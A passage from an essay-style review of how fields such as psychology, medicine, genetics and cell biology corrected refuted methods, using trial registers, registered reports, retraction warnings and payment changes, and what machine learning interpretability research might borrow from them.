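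The simplest example is a machine with two inputs that should switch on when exactly one of them is on. Each weight must exceed the threshold so that either input alone is enough. The threshold cannot be negative, or the machine would switch on with no input. The two weights together therefore also exceed the threshold, so the machine wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert proved much more general results, for example that a perceptron whose detectors each cover only a limited part of a picture cannot always determine whether a figure is in one piece.

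The proofs in Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* were correct, but they covered only networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The popular story, in which the book proved neural networks useless and so ended research on them for years, overstates this result. Researchers already knew that a network with an extra layer can detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first. However, nobody had a good general way to train the extra layer. Minsky and Papert went beyond their proofs when they guessed that studying networks with more layers would turn out to be "sterile".

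The book was only one reason for the decline. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed many of the people involved and found that much of the field had already turned to programs that manipulate symbols. Some researchers kept working on neural networks, including Teuvo Kohonen in Finland and Kunihiko Fukushima in Japan. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that backpropagation, which others had worked out earlier, could train the inner layers. The technique needed units whose output changes smoothly, because a unit that is either on or off gives no gradient to follow.

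The method that recovered therefore differed somewhat from the one Minsky and Papert had refuted. Their theorems still hold for single-layer perceptrons, and the people who succeeded did so by changing the part that had failed. We also can't tell from this case how often persistence succeeds, because historians write about the methods that came back, and hardly anyone records how many years other researchers spent on methods that never did.

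### Signs of reasonable persistence

Outsiders can check how a researcher responds to a negative result, even though they can't see the researcher's motives. There are four things to look for, most of which appear in the cases from machine learning, medicine and psychology.

| Sign | Where people showed it | Where it was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| They cite the negative result | Some defenders of refuted psychology findings cited the replications and argued against them | About four fifths of later papers citing the famous ego depletion study did not cite its replication |
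| They narrow their claims | DeepMind's team stopped expecting SAEs to beat simple methods at detecting known concepts | Many papers still present written reasoning as an explanation of a model's answer |
| They add the missing baseline | Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods matched a promising use of SAEs | 86% of the genetics papers used one interpretability method without comparing it or justifying the choice |
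| They say what would make them stop | No clear example | Defenders of vitamin E could always find another fault in the trials |

Some of these signs are stronger than others. An author can cite a negative result in one sentence without answering the criticism. Narrowing a claim requires more, but a researcher can narrow it to something nobody can test. Running the missing baseline is better evidence, because it takes work and may show that the researcher's own method is unnecessary.

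The most informative sign is a stopping condition that the researcher publishes before the experiment. Someone who audits models with SAEs could promise to stop auditing with them if, across 20 models with planted goals, auditors with SAEs find no more of the goals than auditors without them. Others could then run the test and hold the researcher to the promise. DeepMind's team had no such condition while it was refining its SAEs in 2024.

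The absence of these signs doesn't prove that someone is protecting a career, because an author who has never heard of a refutation won't cite it, narrow a claim in response or run the baseline it shows is needed. One way to check is to send the author the negative result and read their next paper. If that paper makes the same claim with no baseline and no reply to the criticism, ignorance of the result can't explain the omissions.

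## Interventions that sped correction in other fields

In two randomised trials, medical researchers e-mailed authors to say that a journal had retracted a paper they cited, but this changed very little. Some other interventions seem to have worked better, though most of the evidence for them is weaker because it does not come from randomised trials. Together, they target all four steps of correction: publishing a negative result, noticing it, accepting it and acting on it.

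### Naming the main outcome in advance

A clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes. If a drug does nothing and researchers check 20 independent outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Trial registers make it harder to present that false positive as the result the trial was designed to test, because researchers have to name their primary outcome publicly. A 1997 law led to the main American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

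Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large heart-disease trials of drugs and dietary supplements, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published later.

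All the later trials were registered before publication and none of the earlier ones were, so the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge this and checked several other explanations. Placebo use was similar, at 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones, so researchers had not switched to tougher comparisons. Better routine care is harder to rule out. It would leave a new treatment less room to show a benefit, because patients in the comparison group would already do well.

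The best evidence that registration mattered is that in 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary one. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome afterward, they could have reported about half of the later trials as positive, which is close to the earlier rate.

The list of trials also calls for some caution in crediting registration with the drop. Eighteen of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so registration can't have influenced their design, though it could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes at the end. About half of the earlier trials measured stand-ins such as blood pressure or artery width, compared with four of the later ones. This change doesn't explain the drop, because among trials that counted events such as deaths, heart attacks and strokes, the share with a benefit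 also fell, from seven of 14 to one of 21.

In cancer research, by contrast, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones, even after adjusting for sample size and industry sponsorship. One possible reason is that companies registered their most promising trials early. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive heart trials, but how much is unknown.

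The machine learning counterpart to trial registration would be a public register where researchers name their main measure, datasets and baselines before an expensive experiment. Medical journals enforced registration by refusing to publish unregistered trials, and machine learning conferences could do the same. But machine learning experiments have no visible starting point like the recruitment of patients, so a researcher could run 30 experiments privately and register only the one that worked.

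### Accepting a paper before the results exist

In a registered report, reviewers judge the research question and methods before the researchers collect any data. If they approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers stick to the plan. The journal *Cortex* introduced the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it, according to *Practical routes to preregistration*.

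*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared all 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Researchers often use registered reports to repeat doubtful earlier findings, which would lower the share of positive results even if the format itself had no effect. But when Scheel and colleagues left out direct replications, the share rose only to 50%. Registered reports may still differ from standard ones in other ways, because researchers may choose the format for their riskier ideas.

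O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, matched each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period. The gap in this closer comparison was smaller but still large. On average, 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report had at least partial support, compared with 78% in an ordinary paper. She leaves open how much of the gap the format caused.

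Preregistration is a weaker version of the idea, in which researchers post their plan online but no journal promises to publish the results. In *Preregistration in practice*, Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no public plan. The preregistered studies did not have a lower share of positive results. The paper also summarises two earlier comparisons, by Toth and colleagues and by Schäfer and Schwarz, which mixed preregistered studies with registered reports.

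| Comparison | Type of advance plan | Positive results with the plan | Positive results without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| O’Mahony | Registered reports | 46% | 78% |
| Toth and colleagues | Both types | 48% | 66% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Both types | 64% | 79% |
| Van den Akker and colleagues | Preregistration alone | No lower than without it | |

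The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because each team counted hypotheses differently. Still, the pattern suggests that a journal's promise to publish whatever the result matters more than a preregistered plan. An editor can still reject a dull result from a researcher who is bound by such a plan. Many of the studies in van den Akker and colleagues' sample had won a prize that researchers could collect only after publication, so any preregistered studies that failed and went unpublished are missing. The preregistered studies also tended to have larger samples, which would make true effects easier to detect and so raise the share of positive results.

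Registered reports don't seem to be much lower in quality than ordinary papers. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on 19 criteria. The ordinary papers didn't score higher on any of them. O'Mahony also found little difference in how often the two kinds of paper were cited.

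NeurIPS workshops have tried a version of this for machine learning. A journal such as TMLR would suit it better than an annual conference, because the format requires two decisions that may be a year apart. Conference organisers change from year to year, so new organisers would have to honour acceptances that their predecessors gave to papers before the results were in.

### Telling authors about a retraction

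Journals retracted 27 trials by one group of bone researchers between 2015 and 2019. By then the trials had influenced 88 systematic reviews and clinical guidelines whose authors appeared unaware of the retractions. Investigators judged that removing the retracted trials would probably change a finding in 45 of the 88 (51%), and that the change would be substantial in 39, for example from a benefit to no effect.

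For 86 of these publications, the investigators then e-mailed the authors up to three times. They received replies for 44 of the publications. A year later, the authors or journals had taken public action on nine: three notices, five letters and one retraction. Only four of those nine were among the 39 with the most at stake. Five of the nine original publications had no link to the notice or letter.

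The investigators randomised the type of e-mail. Writing to several authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%, but copying in the editor made no difference. Every group was sent e-mails, so we can't tell from the trial how many corrections would have happened anyway, but the e-mails caused at most nine.

The replies suggest that ignorance was only part of the problem, since some authors had known about the retractions and done nothing. For twelve publications, the authors replied that the retracted trials made little or no difference, although the investigators had expected a substantial change in three of them. Other authors thought their paper was too old to bother with, or had no money to redo the analysis. The contact author for one guideline, which had more than 1,500 citations, asked to be taken off the mailing list.

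A much larger trial tested whether e-mails change what authors cite next. In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly split about 16,000 retracted papers into two groups. For 7,958 of them, an automated system called RetractoBot delivered 246,749 e-mails in January and February 2024, notifying authors who had cited the papers of the retractions. Over a year of follow-up, those papers received about as many new citations as the 7,963 whose citing authors were not e-mailed.

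The result is disappointing because 80.6% of the 15,667 recipients who answered a survey question had been unaware of every retraction that the e-mail mentioned. Those answers cover only about 6% of the e-mails, though, and people who already knew may have been less likely to answer. The design may explain some of the failure. RetractoBot e-mailed people who had already cited a retracted paper, but many future citations of that paper will come from people who have never cited it before. Authors who learned of a retraction may also have had no plans to cite the paper again.

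### Warnings at the moment of citing

Reference managers, which researchers use to store papers and format citations, can warn authors about retractions while they are still writing. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* explains that the program checks a user's library against Retraction Watch's database and marks retracted papers. If the user tries to cite one, Zotero asks for confirmation. It also warns about papers that a co-author added, or that a journal retracted after the user cited them. Zotero has had the feature since 2019, according to TUB (2026), the library of Hamburg's technical university. infoDOCKET's *EndNote Adds Retraction Watch Notification Integration* (2021) reported that EndNote, a commercial rival, added a similar feature in November 2021.

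There seems to be no published estimate of how much these warnings reduce citations. DeVito and colleagues think the warnings may already be reducing them, which would make it harder to detect an effect of e-mails. The warnings can fail when a database doesn't pass on a paper's retraction status. A commenter on Retraction Watch's website described downloading the references for 47 retracted papers in bulk. The word "retracted" appeared only in a minor field of each record, and EndNote gave no warning.

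A reference manager could fairly easily test its citation warning by turning it on for a random half of users and counting how many retracted papers each half cites. The test would have to start with new users because existing ones already expect the warning.

The effect of a retraction notice may depend on how soon it appears. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) compared 11,788 retracted papers with similar papers from the same journal and year. Before retraction, the retracted papers had received about 1.3 times as many citations as the comparison papers. Two years after retraction, they received 0.47 times as many, a relative fall of about 64%, which is close to the earlier estimates for biomedicine.

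Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports a very different result for 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher. Journals retracted 23 of the papers and put other notices on 79, but the study found no meaningful effect on citations. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, when citations were near or past their natural peak and other authors had already included the trials in reviews. With only 23 retractions, the study could also have missed a moderate effect.

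Most refuted AI methods will never appear in a retraction database. Even when computer science papers are retracted, the reason is often unclear. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that publishers gave little or no explanation for about 56% of retractions. A closer counterpart to Zotero's warning would be a message from the software that runs the method. Programmers already make packages print a warning when someone calls an outdated function, and the maintainer of an interpretability package could do the same for a method that fails at a common use. But maintainers have no agreed list of refutations to work from. Someone would have to decide, for example, what a warning about Guided Backpropagation should say after years of argument over the randomisation tests.

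### How genetics gave up single-gene studies

In a candidate-gene study, researchers pick a gene that might affect a disease and check whether one version of it is more common in patients than in healthy people. For depression, they often picked genes involved in serotonin, a brain chemical that many antidepressants act on. These studies were cheap, and a small team could do one alone. By 2013, a literature search for genetic association and depression returned more than 1,500 results, covering almost 200 genes, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*.

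The studies often disagreed, so researchers pooled them. Of 26 genes with pooled results, seven showed a significant link with depression, while chance alone would be expected to produce one or two. But pooling can't correct for unpublished negative studies, and the pooled results disagreed too. Of five pooled analyses of the best-known variant, in a serotonin transporter gene, three found a significant link and two did not.

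Border and colleagues (2019) tested 18 of the most popular candidate genes for depression in large samples, the biggest with more than 400,000 people. They found little evidence that variants in these genes affected depression, as *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* summarises. As a group, the candidate genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

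By then most geneticists had already moved on, and stricter publication standards are one possible reason. *Genetics in psychiatry* recounts that the journal *Nature Genetics* published an editorial around 1999 proposing criteria for accepting such studies, including large samples and small p-values. In 2012 the journal *Behavior Genetics* said it would normally expect a new candidate-gene claim to include a well-powered replication. A panel at the US National Institute of Mental Health went further and recommended that researchers abandon candidate-gene studies of psychiatric and behavioural traits, as *Major Depressive Disorder* reports.

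The other reason is that a better method, the genome-wide study, became affordable. It tests around a million common variants at once. The usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives, so researchers divide 0.05 by a million and accept only p-values below 0.00000005. Small samples almost never reach that level for a disease like depression, where each variant has a tiny effect. *Ditching candidate gene association studies* says that researchers moved from candidate-gene studies to genome-wide ones once reading genetic variants had become cheaper and they had formed international collaborations to collect enough patients.

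The timing suggests that the arrival of genome-wide studies mattered more than the rules. *Nature Genetics* proposed its criteria years before genome-wide studies were practical, and researchers kept publishing small candidate-gene studies for more than a decade. But the criteria may have helped the new method start better than the old one, because genome-wide researchers adopted strict thresholds and independent replication early. To separate the two effects, someone could compare how quickly candidate-gene papers declined in journals that adopted a replication rule and in similar journals that didn't, because researchers in both groups would have had the same access to genome-wide methods.

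Some journals also made corrections easier to find. In December 2003, *PLoS Biology* published a paper that linked the gene GAD2 to obesity. In 2005 it published a much larger study by another team that failed to confirm the link. An accompanying editorial, *Replication Publication* (Patterson and Cardon, 2005), explained the decision and referred readers to both papers. This probably helped people who followed the journal, but a single case can't show whether it changed anyone's research.

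Candidate-gene research continues. In *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, researchers in Pakistan found no link between six genes and depression but recommended studying the same genes in more detail. The method has a stronger case in research on how patients respond to drugs, where single genes can have larger effects. *Repositioning candidate gene approaches in the post-GWAS era* accepts it there only if the gene has earlier genome-wide evidence, the plan is written in advance, and the result is replicated in a separate group of patients before anyone draws a conclusion.

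A conference could adopt a similar rule for interpretability papers, requiring a simple baseline and a comparison with a randomised network. RobustBench did something like this for image-classifier defences by running the main test itself. Whether a good replacement exists depends on the task. Linear probes can replace sparse autoencoders for detecting known concepts, but no method for discovering unknown ones is as clearly superior as genome-wide studies were to candidate-gene studies. A rule for discovery papers might therefore only push them to other venues.

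### Identifiers for contaminated cell lines

Laboratories grow lines of human cells in dishes and share them for decades. The most famous line, HeLa, came from Henrietta Lacks, who died of cervical cancer in 1951. HeLa cells grow so vigorously that a few stray ones can take over another culture. Researchers may then think they are studying liver or throat cells when every cell in the dish is HeLa. Geneticists showed in the 1960s that this had happened to many supposedly different lines.

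Researchers continued to use misidentified cell lines. Horbach and Halffman (2017), in *The ghosts of HeLa*, found 32,755 articles that reported research on misidentified cells, and estimated that about half a million other papers had cited those articles. Some of the results may still be sound, since a basic fact about cell division might hold in both HeLa and liver cells, but a test of a liver cancer drug that mistakenly used HeLa cells would be much harder to trust.

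Authors can now give each cell line a unique code, called a Research Resource Identifier. To find the code, they look the line up in a database, where they also see a warning if experts have listed it as misidentified or contaminated. Babic and colleagues (2019) searched the methods sections of about two million papers to see whether this helped. They estimated that 8.6% of the cell lines in the literature were on the problem list, compared with 3.3% of those in the 634 papers that used the identifiers.

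The whole difference can't be credited to the identifiers, because authors who use them may be more careful in general, and some journals that encourage them may have stricter editors. An author who sees the warning only after finishing the experiments may also leave out the identifier, which would make papers with identifiers look better without improving any research. A stronger test would compare journals before and after they made identifiers compulsory, with similar journals as controls.

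This is one of the easier ideas to copy. Each dataset, trained model and explanation method could have an identifier that links to a page listing its known problems, and conferences could ask for the identifiers at submission. Identifiers would have helped with the withdrawn dataset of face photographs, because programmers shared models trained on it without naming it. Machine learning has plenty of places to host such pages, but it has no counterpart to the expert committee that maintains the list of bad cell lines and decides which ones belong on it.

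### Withdrawing a drug or refusing to pay for it

An intervention can also target use directly. In Niven and colleagues' review, use declined in all 13 studies of a deliberate intervention and in 23 of the 26 studies without one. This difference is small, and if interventions had no effect, chance would put all three studies without a decline in the no-intervention group about 28% of the time.

The 13 studies are also fairly similar. Nine followed a drug's withdrawal from the market, which all but guaranteed that prescriptions for it would fall, and seven of those nine were about the same drug, the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx). The more informative finding is that doctors also prescribed less of the related drugs that were still on sale, apparently because they assumed the whole class was dangerous.

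Restricting payment is a less drastic way to speed correction. In 2004, two years after the trial that compared keyhole surgery for arthritic knees with a sham operation, Medicare stopped paying for the surgery when the patient's only complaint was arthritis pain. It could still pay if the knee also locked or caught. Howard, Brophy and Howell (2012) found in *Evidence of No Benefit from Knee Surgery for Osteoarthritis Led to Coverage Changes* that the number of these operations in Florida fell by nearly half between 2001 and 2010.

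That is a larger fall than most of those for stents, but Medicare's decision was only one of several possible causes. The original trial had already received wide publicity, other insurers changed their rules, and a second negative trial appeared in 2008. The exception for locked knees also gave surgeons a reason to record a different diagnosis, as they may have done in England and Ontario. An evaluation would need to count all keyhole knee operations, whatever the diagnosis, and compare patients whose insurer changed its policy with those whose insurer did not.

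The closest thing to a payer in machine learning is an organisation that funds research or buys AI systems. A foundation could refuse to fund an interpretability project without a baseline, and a hospital could refuse to accept a heat map as an explanation unless the seller had tested it. But neither has much influence over a researcher who runs a free package on a university computer. A funder may also never learn which explanation method a project used, whereas an insurer receives a bill for each operation. Maintainers can delete a method from a package, but they have less power than a drug regulator because users can keep the old version.

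### Advice to doctors and patients

When the Women's Health Initiative reported the risks of hormone therapy in 2002, most women and doctors heard about them from the news. Roumie and colleagues (2004) studied a programme that educated patients and their doctors and changed how the doctors provided care. According to Niven and colleagues, more women stopped taking hormones after this programme than after the media coverage alone.

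The result is plausible, since a woman who gets a personal message learns that the news applies to her and has a reason to raise it with her doctor. But the researchers tracked use over time and did not assign women at random. Some women had presumably been thinking about the news for months before the programme began and would have stopped soon anyway. On the other hand, those who had already stopped may have been the easiest to persuade, which would make the programme's success with the rest more impressive.

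A trial with another drug provides better evidence for contacting patients. General practices sent some patients a leaflet about cutting down on acid-reducing pills they no longer needed. Krol and colleagues (2004), who randomised whole practices, found that the leaflet reduced use. Niven and colleagues add that the patients' original symptoms did not come back, so most probably had little reason to start taking the pills again.

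Both programmes depended on knowing who was using the treatment. A company could do the same internally by searching its code for a refuted method, writing to the teams that rely on it and giving them a working replacement. Outside a company, nobody has the equivalent of a prescription record. A package's maintainer can see millions of downloads but usually doesn't know who made them or why.

General advice has a weaker record. Choosing Wisely, a campaign that began in the United States in 2012, asked medical societies to list tests and treatments that doctors and patients should question. Niven and colleagues counted 67 lists of five items each. *Early Trends Among Seven Recommendations From the Choosing Wisely Campaign* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2015) used insurance claims to track seven of the listed practices. Two became slightly less common. Scans for simple headaches, for example,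 fell from 14.9% of patients to 13.4%. Two others became more common, including the use of anti-inflammatory drugs by people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease. The remaining three hardly changed.

Those figures cover only the first year or two, and there was no comparison group, so the campaign may have slowed a rise that would otherwise have been steeper. Similar advice in Britain did no better. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which writes guidance for the health service, had issued 1,347 "do not do" recommendations by the time of Niven and colleagues' review. One study in their table found that reminders about a few of these, on caesarean sections for women with hepatitis and on some fertility procedures, did not change what doctors did.

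A list like this would be the easiest of these interventions for machine learning to copy. A group of interpretability researchers could publish five uses of popular methods that people should question, such as showing a heat map as proof that a classifier looks at the right thing. The results in medicine suggest that the list alone would change few people's habits. It would be more useful to reviewers and package maintainers, who could cite it when they ask for a baseline or add a warning.
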